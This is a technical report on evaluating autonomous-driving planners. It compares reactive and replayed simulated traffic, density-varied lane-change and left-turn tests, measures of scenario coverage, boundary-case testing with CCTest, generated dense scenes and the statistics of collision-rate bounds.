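Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the IDM cars in the nuPlan benchmark with a diffusion model. The model assigns a separate noise level to each car at each moment, so it can take in the ego vehicle's latest position ten times per second and revise the other cars' paths. Only the k cars with the highest interaction scores react, and the rest replay the recording. The score is

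w₁ · e^(−d/D) + w₂ · (relative speed / highest relative speed) + w₃ · (1 − |cos Δθ|)

where d is the distance to the ego vehicle, D a threshold distance, Δθ the difference in heading, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights.

The heading term works poorly for the left turn. Before the turn, an oncoming car's heading differs from the ego vehicle's by 180°, so the term is zero. A car waiting at a red light on the cross street gets the full value, although the ego vehicle can ignore it. The oncoming car can still qualify based on its distance and speed.

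A fixed k also confounds a density test. With k = 10, half the cars react in a scene with 20 cars, but only a tenth in a scene with 100.

The learned traffic is more realistic than IDM traffic by Peng and colleagues' measures. Its distribution of times to collision was much closer to that of the recordings, with a divergence of 0.015 compared with 0.062 for IDM, where 0 means identical. IDM cars generally kept larger margins than real drivers, yet 2.3% of them collided with the ego vehicle, compared with 1.5% of vehicles in the learned traffic. Peng and colleagues attribute the higher collision rate to IDM responding only to the vehicle directly ahead.

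The next table compares planners on Test14-Hard, a set of difficult nuPlan scenarios. The scores run from 0 to 100 and combine safety, progress and comfort. The scores for replayed traffic come from *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from Peng and colleagues. PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner that tries several speeds and sideways offsets along its lane and picks the best. PDM-Hybrid adds a learned component to it. Diffusion-Planner, PlanTF and UrbanDriver learned to imitate recorded drivers.

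| Planner | Replayed traffic | IDM traffic | Learned traffic (nuPlan-R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 86.0 | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 66.0 | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PDM-Closed | 65.1 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner | 76.0 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| IDM as planner | 56.2 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PlanTF | 69.7 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| UrbanDriver | 50.4 | 49.1 | 55.7 |

The first row is the clearest evidence that traffic alone can change a score. The ego vehicle follows the same human path in all three columns, but its score drops by 17 points when IDM cars replace the recorded ones.

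When Peng and colleagues replaced IDM traffic with learned traffic in a test of eight planners, PDM-Hybrid and PDM-Closed fell from first and second place to third and fourth, while Diffusion-Planner rose from third to first and PlanTF from fifth to second. They conclude that rule-based planners had benefited from the simple behaviour of IDM cars, and that learned planners improve in realistic traffic. But the score of one learned planner, RasterModel, fell from 52.4 to 51.1. On a random set of scenarios, the order of all eight planners stayed the same, so the choice of traffic mattered most in the hard cases.

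The learned traffic gives almost the same scores as plain replay. Across the six planners, the two differ by 2.4 points on average and produce the same ranking, while learned and IDM traffic differ by 8.0 points on average. Real drivers may seldom need to react to the ego vehicle in these scenes, so a good model of them would resemble a recording. A less flattering explanation is that the learned cars hardly react. This could be because many of them are replayed, and the model also receives goals that may pull the others back to their recorded paths. Parking the ego vehicle across the oncoming lane and checking whether the learned cars brake would help decide between these explanations.

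Part of PDM-Closed's 10-point gain in IDM traffic may come from how Test14-Hard's scenarios were selected, because they are ones where PDM-Closed does badly. If that selection used replayed traffic, a change of traffic would tend to raise the planner's score. On Val14, a more ordinary set, Nie and colleagues report PDM-Closed scores of 92.8 in replayed traffic and 92.1 in IDM traffic. The learned planners did worse in IDM traffic on Val14 as well as on the hard set. On Val14, Diffusion-Planner fell from 89.9 to 82.8, and PLUTO, another planner trained mainly by imitation, fell from 88.9 to 78.1.

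Nie and colleagues also tested several planners in their own learned traffic, again on the hard scenarios. PLUTO beat PDM-Closed by 70.0 to 65.1 in replayed traffic and by 76.6 to 65.5 in the learned traffic, but lost by 59.7 to 75.2 in IDM traffic. When Nie and colleagues made up to two of the learned cars deliberately hostile, PLUTO's score fell by only 3 points. The scores from the learned traffic aren't standard nuPlan scores, but the 17-point gap between PLUTO's scores in IDM traffic and ordinary learned traffic is too large to ignore.

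### Where low scores come from

Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, looked at individual failures. They took the 51 scenarios in Val14 where PDM-Closed scored below 60 and worked out what had gone wrong in each:

| Cause | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| The ego vehicle started off the road or too close to an obstacle | 13 |
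| An object suddenly appeared in front of it | 7 |
| An IDM car drove unsafely, for example through a red light | 8 |
| A replayed pedestrian and the ego vehicle collided | 6 |
| An IDM car ignored the ego vehicle in a merging lane | 4 |
| The planner made a basic mistake, such as getting stuck at a stop line | 13 |

The simulator or its road users contributed to 38 of the 51 low scores. This share is large because PDM-Closed makes few mistakes in these scenarios, and it would be smaller for a weaker planner. Similar simulator faults caused most of the nuPlan collisions in Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' self-play study.

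More traffic is likely to make most of these causes more common. Each extra IDM car could run a red light, and a crowded road leaves fewer safe places to start the ego vehicle. A tester who examines failures only at the highest density could mistake the resulting failures for weaknesses in the policy. Sorting the failures at every density into the same categories would show which kinds increase with traffic.

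### Near-collisions in learned traffic

A learned traffic model can match real traffic on average and still drive dangerously. In *Enactor*, Ranjan, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model on six hours of simulated traffic at a signalized intersection in Gainesville, Florida. They then ran a 4,000-second simulation in which the model drove every vehicle after a short start-up period for each one. They repeated this for a version of the intersection without the eastbound and westbound middle lanes, training the model on new data for that layout.

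| | First intersection: source data | First intersection: Enactor | Altered intersection: source data | Altered intersection: Enactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions | 32 | 366 | 42 | 534 |
| Red-light violations | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean speed (m/s) | 2.82 | 2.68 | 2.52 | 2.35 |
| Mean travel time (s) | 28.2 | 28.8 | 32.3 | 33.4 |

A near-collision here means that the time to collision between two vehicles fell below a safety threshold. Enactor produced 11 to 13 times as many near-collisions as there were in the source data, although its speeds and travel times were only 2 to 7% off. Some vehicles didn't slow down enough as they caught up with the one in front. An earlier version was worse, with 577 near-collisions and 199 red-light violations at the first intersection. Ranjan and colleagues improved it by giving the model the position of each neighbouring vehicle's rear bumper.

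The source data come from SUMO, a traffic simulator with rule-based drivers, so the comparison doesn't show how Enactor differs from real traffic. Cautious rule-based drivers may have fewer near-collisions than people do. Still, the model failed to reproduce the safety of the traffic it learned from, and average speed and travel time would not have revealed the problem.

Such traffic could hit the policy's car from behind while it waits normally to turn left. These errors would probably become more frequent as density rises, because longer queues mean more cars catching up with others. A learned traffic model also has its own training distribution, so moving to an unfamiliar layout or a density that was rare in the recordings can affect both the policy and the simulated drivers. Testers can get a baseline by removing the tested policy and letting the traffic model drive every vehicle. If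 near-collisions per vehicle rise with density in that run, the traffic model has either become worse or reproduced a real increase in risk. Comparing the run with recordings at the same densities can help tell which.

### Lane changes at three densities

Hallgarten and colleagues built *interPlan*, a benchmark of 80 scenarios made by altering nuPlan recordings. Thirty of them require the ego vehicle to change lanes in low, medium or high traffic density. Cars are at most 100, 50 or 33 metres apart, or at least about 10, 20 or 30 vehicles per kilometre in each lane. Lane changes provide little evidence about crossing oncoming traffic at an intersection, but these scenarios are useful here because they vary the density and the other drivers' behaviour separately.

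At each density, three scenarios have conservative drivers, who brake as soon as the ego vehicle enters their lane, three have assertive drivers, who react only once it has fully merged, and four have a mixture. Hallgarten and colleagues combine the three kinds of scenario in their scores, so the scores don't show whether density matters more when other drivers are assertive. A tester could score each kind separately, but three or four scenarios per kind would be too few to measure the effect well.

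| Planner | Low density | Medium density | High density | Reached the goal lane | No collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 62 | 62 | 62 | 0% | 100% |
| IDM with lane changes | 71 | 21 | 70 | 52% | 80% |
| DTPP (learned) | 40 | 36 | 34 | 33% | 93% |
| Language model with PDM-Closed | 81 | 48 | 80 | 43% | 87% |

PDM-Closed's score stayed constant at 62 points because it can't change lanes. It never reached the goal lane, and its points came from driving safely and comfortably in the wrong lane.

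The two rule-based planners that change lanes had their worst results at medium density. Conflicts may be most frequent at that density, but a few unusually hard scenarios could also explain both planners' low scores, because each density has only ten scenarios and a collision reduces a scenario's score to zero.

Some of the collisions happened because IDM with lane changes relied on a car approaching from behind to brake, and an assertive driver didn't. Whether this counts as the planner's mistake depends on how often real drivers behave like that, which the benchmark isn't designed to measure. Hallgarten and colleagues aimed to simulate varied and reasonable drivers, and left realism to other research.

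Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, later extended PDM-Closed so that it can change lanes and look for a new route at every step. The extended planner, RAD, scored 72 overall on interPlan, compared with 42 for PDM-Closed. LAD, a planner built on a language model, scored 40, and the two combined scored 74. Most of the gain therefore came from giving a rule-based planner an ability it had lacked, which suggests that PDM-Closed's low score had little to do with dense traffic.

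Nie and colleagues report results for two versions of the benchmark, on which PDM-Closed scores 69.6 and 41.8. Only the 41.8 agrees with the 42 in the other papers. On that second version, their AWM-Planner scored 45.9 and PLUTO 42.9. These overall scores also cover obstacles, accident sites and jaywalkers, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better driving in dense traffic.

### More frequent replanning at a Frankfurt intersection

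The simulation settings can matter as much as the traffic model. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) used a trajectory predictor to drive the ego vehicle at a busy Frankfurt intersection recorded by drone. Each run lasted six seconds and used replayed traffic. They varied how often the model made a new plan, and compared a version trained only on recordings with one also trained in simulation to recover from its own errors. The table shows the share of runs with a collision.

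| New plan every | 6 s | 3 s | 2 s | 1.5 s | 1 s | 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on recordings only | 1.4% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 5.9% | 10.1% | 14.0% |
| Also trained in simulation | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 5.8% |

Frequent replanning gives the model's errors more chances to build up, even though each new plan uses more recent information. The model plans only once with a six-second interval, but twelve times with a half-second one. The same model therefore looks fairly safe or very unsafe depending on the replanning interval, which is unrelated to the traffic.

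Yadav and Meisen chose replayed traffic because with reactive cars the result would also depend on how well the simulation predicts their reactions. This makes the comparison between the two versions fair, and the 8-point difference at half a second is good evidence that training in simulation helped. The collision rates are less trustworthy, because a car half a metre out of position in dense traffic may hit a replayed car that would have moved over or braked in reality. Repeating the half-second runs with reactive traffic would show roughly how many of the collisions happen because the other cars can't respond.

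On nuScenes, which has less dense traffic, the version trained only on recordings collided in 3.0% of runs when it planned once and 4.0% when it replanned every half-second. Yadav and Meisen attribute the much steeper rise in Frankfurt to its denser traffic. They may be right, but the datasets also differ in their roads and in how they were recorded.

Traffic also affects what a policy learns in training. On nuScenes, with a new plan every second, the collision rate was 2.24% after training with replayed cars, 2.10% with reactive ones and 2.00% with a mixture. These differences are hardly larger than the variation between runs. In the first second of driving, training with reactive cars led to over 23% fewer collisions than training with replayed ones, but in the last two seconds training with replayed cars gave better results. Yadav and Meisen suspect that the reactive cars become too passive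 over time. The test used replayed traffic, which may also have favoured policies trained with it.

### Whether the conflict occurs and can be avoided

A density test at the left turn is meant to make the ego vehicle respond to oncoming cars. If the ego vehicle approaches more slowly than the tester expected, an oncoming car on a fixed schedule may pass before it arrives. The run then counts as a success, although the policy never had to respond to that car. Rong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, therefore judge each run first by whether the intended conflict occurred and then by how the policy handled it.

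Their orchestrator watches the simulation and adjusts the other cars as it runs. If the ego vehicle is late, the orchestrator can slow the oncoming car, change another car's route, or give the role to a car that is farther away. It checks four conditions at every step:

- Some car is on course to collide with the ego vehicle.
- The chosen car can still reach the crossing point while the ego vehicle is there.
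- No third car blocks or hits either of them first.
- The background cars don't collide with one another.

Rong and colleagues compared the orchestrator with three other methods in CARLA. They used two ego policies, an assertive and a conservative version of IDM, neither of which had played a part in setting up the scenarios. The table shows how many of three attempts produced the intended scenario, averaged over the two policies.

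| Method | Left turn | All six kinds of scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script with triggers (OSC2Runner) | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Learned traffic (ProSim) | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Script that a language model adjusts (LASER) | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Orchestrator | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The numbers are small, and two versions of IDM probably differ less than two learned policies would. The results still show that a scenario's intended conflict may not occur when the policy changes. A cautious policy could score better than an assertive one because it met fewer of these conflicts. Testers can guard against this by reporting failures as a share of the runs in which the conflict occurred, alongside the usual rate per run.

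The orchestrator's four conditions don't require that the ego vehicle be able to avoid the collision. At the left turn, whether it can depends on when the oncoming car changes speed. An ego vehicle moving at 5 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, needs about 4.6 metres to stop. If the oncoming car speeds up while the ego vehicle is 8 metres from the oncoming lane, the ego vehicle can still wait. At 3 metres, it can't stop in time and may not be able to clear the lane either, so a collision isn't evidence about the policy's judgement.

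A solvability check that uses a reference driver, like Elsayed and colleagues' hand-written one, can help explain the 12-point drop at the start of this section. Suppose the tester ran 100 turns at each density, so the policy failed 8 in light traffic and 20 in dense traffic. The tester then repeats each failed turn with a competent reference driver, using the same starting positions and traffic model. If the reference driver completes 7 of the 8 and 12 of the 20, the tester can attribute those failures to the policy, and the increase from 7 to 12 explains 5 points of the drop. The other 7 points remain unexplained, because the turns that the reference driver also failed may have been impossible or merely too hard for it. Repeating only the failed turns can't reveal false successes, so the tester would also need to repeat some of the successful turns with oncoming cars that take a second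 to react.

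## What it means for a test set to cover intersections and traffic

Even with a perfect simulator, a tester has to decide which intersections and how much traffic to simulate. The claim that a test set "covers" an operational design domain has no definite meaning until the tester states the space of conditions that the tests could include and a measure of how much of that space they do include. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) argues that distance driven and the number of simulated scenarios don't qualify as measures, because neither has an upper limit that could count as 100%.

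The examples below use a space with six factors:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Layout | T-junction, right-angled four-way, skewed four-way |
| Control | signals, stop signs, yield signs |
| Lanes in each direction | 1, 2, 3 |
| Density (vehicles per kilometre) | 5, 10, 20, 40 |
| Manoeuvre | left, straight, right |
| Other drivers | cautious, average, assertive |

Multiplying the numbers of values gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 972 cells. The space leaves out pedestrians, weather and parked vans that block the view, so even a test of all 972 cells would provide no evidence about them. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, likewise notes that methods that group similar scenarios cover the space only as well as the chosen features describe it.

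### Four measures of coverage

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of parameter bins the test set fills, where each value of each factor is a bin. This space has 19 bins, and four runs, one at each density, can fill them all. But the policy might turn left only at 5 vehicles per kilometre, and face 40 per kilometre only while turning right at a T-junction. The test set would then score 100% even though it includes no left turns in heavy traffic.

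The second measure, t-way combinatorial coverage, is the share of all combinations of t values from different factors that appear in at least one run. With t = 1 it equals the share of bins hit, and with t = 6 it equals the share of all 972 cells hit. Testers often choose t = 2, called pairwise coverage. A test set can also reach 100% pairwise coverage and still miss the left turn across heavy oncoming traffic, as the worked example below shows.

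Coverage of the distribution met on the road instead adds up the exposure weights p(c) of the cells tested:

road coverage = sum of p(c) over all cells c with at least one run

In the earlier example with four policies, a test set with only right-angled intersections has a road coverage of 85%, but it would never reveal policy A's weakness at busy skewed intersections.

Coverage of known failure conditions is the share of listed dangerous situations that the test set includes. Such lists often come from accident records, but *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* reports that coverage isn't explicitly discussed for methods based on these records. The lists may also miss failures that are typical of driving policies but rare among human drivers. For example, most of the failed turns in Gao and colleagues' closed-loop tests involved no other vehicle, so a list of crashes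 between vehicles would have missed them.

A listed situation can also count as covered even if it hardly occurred in the tests. The CARLA Leaderboard, a benchmark of long simulated routes, includes ten kinds of situation from a US list of 37 that precede crashes. One is the unprotected left turn with oncoming traffic. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark sets the lights so that oncoming cars may go, but doesn't place an oncoming car there. One arrives only if the random positions and routes of 100 to 200 background vehicles happen to bring it there. A test set could therefore include this turn dozens of times with few oncoming cars close enough to affect it.

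The first two measures need no data about real traffic, but they weight rare and common cells equally. Road coverage favours ordinary driving, and failure coverage favours dangers already found. A tester who reports only one of the four measures can usually raise the score without making the test much better.

### Every pair of values in 14 runs

The six factors have 150 pairs of values, and each run contains 15 of them. Pairing each of the four densities with each of the three layouts takes 12 runs, so no test set with full pairwise coverage can be smaller. This space needs at least 13 runs, because in a 12-run set each density would have to appear exactly once with each value of every other factor. At most four three-valued factors can meet that condition while also having all the pairs among them covered, and this space has five.

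A covering array is a list of runs that contains every pair at least once. One common way to build it is to add one factor at a time:

1. List the 12 combinations of density and layout, one per row.
2. Add a column for control, and choose the value in each row that covers the most pairs not yet covered.
3. Do the same for the remaining factors.
4. Add rows for any pairs that are still missing.

Some combinations are impossible. If the ego vehicle always approaches a T-junction from the stem, it can't drive straight on. This rules out 108 of the 972 cells, but only one of the 150 pairs. Deleting every run that contains the impossible pair would also delete the other pairs in those runs. The tester therefore has to forbid the pair while filling in the rows, so that the other pairs end up in runs that are possible. The array below does this in 14 runs:

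| Run | Density | Layout | Control | Lanes | Manoeuvre | Other drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | T-junction | signals | 1 | left | assertive |
| 2 | 5 | right-angled | stop | 2 | left | average |
| 3 | 5 | skewed | yield | 3 | straight | cautious |
| 4 | 10 | T-junction | stop | 2 | right | cautious |
| 5 | 10 | right-angled | yield | 3 | straight | assertive |
| 6 | 10 | skewed | signals | 1 | left | average |
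| 7 | 20 | T-junction | stop | 3 | left | cautious |
| 8 | 20 | right-angled | yield | 1 | right | assertive |
| 9 | 20 | skewed | signals | 2 | straight | average |
| 10 | 40 | T-junction | yield | 2 | left | average |
| 11 | 40 | right-angled | signals | 3 | right | cautious |
| 12 | 40 | skewed | stop | 2 | straight | assertive |
| 13 | 5 | skewed | signals | 3 | right | average |
| 14 | 40 | right-angled | stop | 1 | straight | cautious |

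The first 12 runs leave eight possible pairs uncovered, such as a right turn at a skewed intersection. Runs 13 and 14 each cover four of them.

The array has full pairwise coverage, but it includes the left turn across oncoming traffic only in runs 2 and 6, at 5 and 10 vehicles per kilometre. The other three left turns start from the stem of a T-junction, where there is no oncoming traffic. A policy that fails every left turn across oncoming cars at 20 or more vehicles per kilometre could therefore pass all 14 runs. That failure depends on three values at once: a four-way layout, a left turn and dense traffic. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 36 runs, because density and two other factors have 4 × 3 × 3 combinations. The 14 runs can cover at most 280 of the 617 possible three-value combinations.

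Pairwise coverage also makes failures hard to explain. If the policy fails run 10, any of the 15 pairs in that run could be responsible, or none of them. The array also can't isolate an interaction effect between layout and density, because the other four factors change from run to run. The array is best used as a first search for failures that takes few runs, followed by a full test of the factors that matter most. For the left turn, crossing the two four-way layouts with three lane counts and four densities takes 24 cells if the control and the other drivers stay the same.

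### An intersection in an industrial scenario library

Companies that sell testing software face the same choice of factors. Foretellix's *Nav intersection*, a page of documentation for one such company's scenario library, lists the items that the software records whenever the ego vehicle drives through an intersection. Nine of them are specific to intersections:

| Item | Bins |
|---|---|
| Intersection type | four-way, T-junction, Y-junction, other |
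| Legs leading in | 0 to 9 |
| Legs leading out | 0 to 9 |
| Lanes on the ego vehicle's road | 1 to 6 |
| Stop sign | yes, no |
| Traffic light | yes, no |
| Change of the light | four, such as green to yellow |
| Direction of travel | nine, such as left, slight left and sharp left |
| Protection | five, such as protected, unprotected, or a change between them |

These items have 52 bins in total, which ten well-chosen runs could fill if every combination were possible. The bins can be combined in 1,728,000 ways, but many of these are impossible, such as a T-junction with nine legs or a changing traffic light at an intersection without lights.

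The left turn in this report's example would count as four-way, traffic light, unprotected and left. Foretellix's page doesn't list the number of oncoming lanes, so crossing one lane and crossing three can count as the same case. It doesn't list traffic density either, so a tester could fill every bin on empty roads. A skewed exit is recorded only indirectly, if it makes the turn count as slight or sharp.

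Other items describe how the ego vehicle drove, such as its lowest speed and its hardest braking in steps of 1 metre per second squared. A policy that brakes gently will leave the hard-braking bins empty, however many scenarios the tester runs. Low coverage of these bins may mean that the tests were too easy or that the policy drove well. Testers should therefore keep separate scores for the conditions they set and the outcomes the policy influences.

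### Scoring a database of recorded scenarios

Many test scenarios come from recordings of real traffic, so the recordings also need a coverage score. De Gelder and colleagues label each recorded scenario with a category, such as a left turn, and with tags, such as "skewed intersection". If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, the score is

coverage(n) = [sum over all L and C of min(n, N(L, C))] / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

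The tester chooses n, the number of examples wanted for each combination of tag and category. Examples beyond n don't increase coverage, so thousands of ordinary scenarios can't make up for missing examples of other combinations.

Suppose a database has two categories, left turns and straight crossings, and two tags, "skewed" and "heavy traffic". It contains 4 skewed left turns, 200 left turns in heavy traffic, 12 skewed crossings and 300 crossings in heavy traffic. If each count is capped at n = 10, the score is (4 + 10 + 10 + 10)/40, or 85%. Six more skewed left turns would raise it to 100%. But all ten skewed left turns could be in light traffic, because the formula counts each tag separately. One solution is to add a combined tag for skewed intersections in heavy traffic.

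De Gelder and colleagues tested the score on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories and used 18 tags. Coverage was 100% for n = 10, and their published counts give about 97% for n = 100. The rarest combination, in which another vehicle moved right while the ego vehicle changed lanes with a vehicle behind it, had only 12 examples.

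De Gelder and colleagues found that about 75% of the recorded driving belonged to at least one scenario. They note that adding a category for having no vehicle in front would raise this to 100%, though the tester would have no more data than before. They also warn that very general categories, such as "driving on a motorway", can reach full coverage while leaving out the path of an important road user.

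### What standards and regulators ask for

A UN working party's safety framework requires test scenarios to cover the operational design domain adequately, according to de Gelder and colleagues. They leave the target coverage score to future research and expect it to depend on the tags, the categories and n.

The international standard ISO 34503 (2023) sets out how to describe an operational design domain, and ISO 34504 (2024) lists tags for sorting scenarios. De Gelder and colleagues suggest using both standards to choose the tags in their formula. ISO 34502 (2022) describes a full process for scenario-based safety evaluation, but it covers limited-access highways, so it is less useful for intersections. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

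In the European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 sets the procedures for type approval, the official check that a new vehicle model must pass, for fully automated vehicles in four use cases. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the global UN rules adopted on 24 June 2026 require evidence from simulation, track tests and real-world trials, as well as virtual testing tools that meet credibility criteria. The automated system must also drive at least as well as a competent human driver. These reported requirements concern the kinds of evidence and the standard of driving, so an assessor would still need to know which space and which measure a manufacturer used to check its claim of adequate coverage.

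Reports differ on when the UN rules take effect. WAM expected them to enter into force about a month after adoption. In The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the secretary of the responsible UN working party gives January 2027, which is probably the more reliable date. If that date is right, the rules don't yet apply as of October 2026.

The legal effect of the rules will also vary by country. Countries that apply them under a 1958 agreement will accept vehicles approved in one another's territory without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted to add the same rules to a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition.

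### Testing at the boundary between waiting and going

A tester can concentrate on situations where a small change alters the right decision, instead of spreading tests over the whole space. Li and colleagues used this approach, called critical configuration testing (CCTest), to test four published autopilots. They argue that safe driving depends on a limited number of conflicts, such as merging or crossing, and that each involves only a few vehicles.

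For a crossing, they consider the ego vehicle, a car arriving on the road with priority, and a stationary car beyond the crossing point. The ego vehicle can safely wait if it has room to brake before the crossing. It can safely go if two conditions hold:

speed limit × time to clear the crossing ≤ distance of the arriving car

braking distance from the exit speed ≤ distance to the stationary car

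In the left turn, the ego vehicle needs 4 seconds to cross from a standstill. If oncoming cars may drive at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), the nearest one must be at least 56 metres away. CCTest would put a car at that distance, then move it closer and farther away in steps to find where the policy switches from waiting to going.

One argument for these boundary cases is that each has at least one safe solution, so a crash is a fault in the driving. Li and colleagues ensure this by calculating each case from the tested car's own measured acceleration and braking. A second argument is that the cases are the hardest of their kind, since a car arriving at the speed limit leaves less time than a slower one at the same distance. Random traffic produces few such cases. With 480 oncoming cars per hour arriving at random, the next car is within half a second of the 4-second boundary only 8% of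 the time.

Li and colleagues tested merging, changing lanes, crossing at a yield sign and crossing as a light turns yellow. They also ran the autopilots on four sets of CARLA Leaderboard routes. The table gives the lowest and highest of each autopilot's four Leaderboard scores, out of 100.

| Autopilot | Leaderboard scores | CCTest: changing lanes | CCTest: light turning yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
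| InterFuser | 56–80 | collides near the boundary | mostly crosses safely |
| TransFuser | 49–76 | never changes lanes | always stops |
| MILE | 10–66 | never changes lanes | mostly crosses safely |
| LMDrive | 20–42 | never changes lanes | crosses too late or turns off its route |

At the yield sign, none of the four waited safely for the arriving car. InterFuser, the best on the Leaderboard, could safely cross from a standstill if the other car was at least 24 metres away. When the car was only 5 to 15 metres away and the exit was clear, InterFuser drove into the crossing every time, so both cars were in it at once. LMDrive often turned right instead of driving straight on, and sometimes ended up on the pavement.

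On the Leaderboard, InterFuser and LMDrive had no collisions at yield signs, stop signs or uncontrolled crossings, and InterFuser, TransFuser and LMDrive had no merging collisions. CCTest found collisions for all four autopilots, both when merging and when crossing.

The Leaderboard also makes it hard to tell who caused a crash. Background vehicles caused 25 of the 104 collisions in its ordinary traffic, but the score penalises those 25 like any other. Some of its planned situations may make a crash unavoidable, such as when a cyclist rides into the side of the car. TransFuser came second on the Leaderboard even though it caused the most collisions in ordinary traffic.

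CCTest also missed serious faults. InterFuser and MILE did well when the light turned yellow, but further tests showed that they drove through a light that was already red. They had probably passed the yellow-light test because they ignored the light. The Leaderboard detected this fault because its routes include ordinary red lights.

The results also weaken the case for testing only at the boundary. Every autopilot failed at least one easier case after passing a harder one of the same kind. A safe solution to the harder case would also have worked in the easier one, but the autopilots didn't always use it. Their behaviour also varied between identical runs. In five attempts at one merging test, InterFuser waited safely, merged safely and collided in two different ways.

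CCTest's developers made this comparison themselves, and it covers only slow driving. The autopilots' top speeds were 4 to 6.5 metres per second (14 to 23 km/h), and Li and colleagues warn that testing at these speeds may hide faults that appear at higher ones. Like the two-vehicle roundabout test, CCTest can't reproduce the effects of heavy traffic, so it complements a test across traffic densities. A tester could use boundary cases to check the gap decision at each layout, then add traffic to see whether the decision changes.

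### Generated scenes for empty cells

Some cells stay empty because few or no recordings exist for them. Busy scenes are scarce in Argoverse 2, for example. *HiD2* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) filled this gap by adding artificial cars to recorded scenes.

Yang and colleagues started from recorded scenes with more than 40 road users and added ten cars to each, producing 55,000 dense scenes for Argoverse 2. They divided each lane of the map into cells 4 metres long and marked which were occupied. Each added car moves from cell to cell according to rules for driving straight, turning, changing lanes and overtaking, and it can't enter a cell occupied by a recorded road user. A final step smooths each car's jumps between cells into a continuous path. The new scenes cover the upper end of the density range, but they add no new layouts.

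The main objection is that a generated scene may be dense without resembling real dense traffic. Yang and colleagues checked realism with five measures, three of which are below, and took lower values to mean more realistic and safer traffic.

| Measure | Recorded scenes (Argoverse 2) | Generated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Jerk, how abruptly acceleration changes (m/s³) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Vehicles involved in a collision | 7.2% | 5.1% |
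| Positions off the road | 14.2% | 11.4% |

By this standard, the generated scenes are more realistic than the recordings. The high values for real traffic probably come mostly from errors in the recorded positions, which can make two cars appear to overlap. A better test would first remove these measurement errors, then count any difference from real traffic, in either direction, as a flaw.

None of the five measures checks whether drivers respond to one another as people do. The recorded cars keep the speeds they had with fewer vehicles around them, whereas real drivers usually slow down as traffic gets denser. The added cars also have to give way to the recorded ones, regardless of the traffic rules. If a recorded car turns left through a gap and the software adds an oncoming car to that gap, the oncoming car must adjust its timing or route, although it has priority. A predictor trained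 on many such scenes could learn that oncoming cars yield to turning ones.

The evidence that the scenes improve predictors is also weaker than it first appears. The reductions in QCNet's and DeMo's minADE mentioned earlier come from training only on generated scenes and testing on other generated scenes. On ordinary recorded scenes, the same models did 0.5% and 2.7% worse than those trained on recordings. When Yang and colleagues trained on both kinds of data, minADE in scenes with more than 90 road users fell by 1.9% for QCNet and 7.9% for DeMo, but they don't specify whether those test scenes were recorded or generated.

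Generated scenes are still useful for finding possible failures, which a tester can then try to reproduce on a test track or with a different traffic model. Passing generated scenes is weaker evidence than passing recorded ones. To measure the difference, the tester can take a cell that already has recordings, such as left turns at right-angled intersections in heavy traffic, and generate scenes for it without using those recordings. If policies score about the same on both sets, results from generated scenes in a neighbouring empty cell are more trustworthy. If the scores differ widely, the tester should report the empty cell as untested, even though the coverage score would count it as filled.

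## How many runs, where, and with what weight

Once the tester has chosen the cells, each one needs enough runs to support a conclusion. If a policy collides in a fraction r of its left turns and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no collision in n runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all without a collision | 95% upper bound on the collision rate |
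|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

VLADriveBench allots three runs to each scenario. Even if all three are free of collisions, they can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a policy that crashes in six turns out of ten. After n runs without a collision, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate is about 3/n, a good approximation from about 30 runs upwards. For 300 clean runs the bound is 1%, and a single collision in 300 runs raises it to about 1.6%.

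Running each of the 972 cells 300 times would take 291,600 runs, or 101 days on one machine at 30 seconds of computing per run. Even then, a policy that collides in 1% of turns in every cell would show no collisions in about 48 cells.

### Sites as the unit of sampling

The bound assumes that each run is drawn independently from the conditions the tester wants to describe. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) includes this assumption by defining the estimated crash rate as the share of crashes among scenarios drawn independently from the distribution found in ordinary traffic.

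Three hundred turns at one intersection can meet this condition for traffic, because the cars start in different places each time, but they count as only one sample of layout.

Let S be the number of sites, m the number of runs at each, σ the standard deviation of the true failure rate between sites, and v the average variance between runs at the same site. The standard error of the overall failure rate is then

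standard error = √(σ²/S + v/(S·m))

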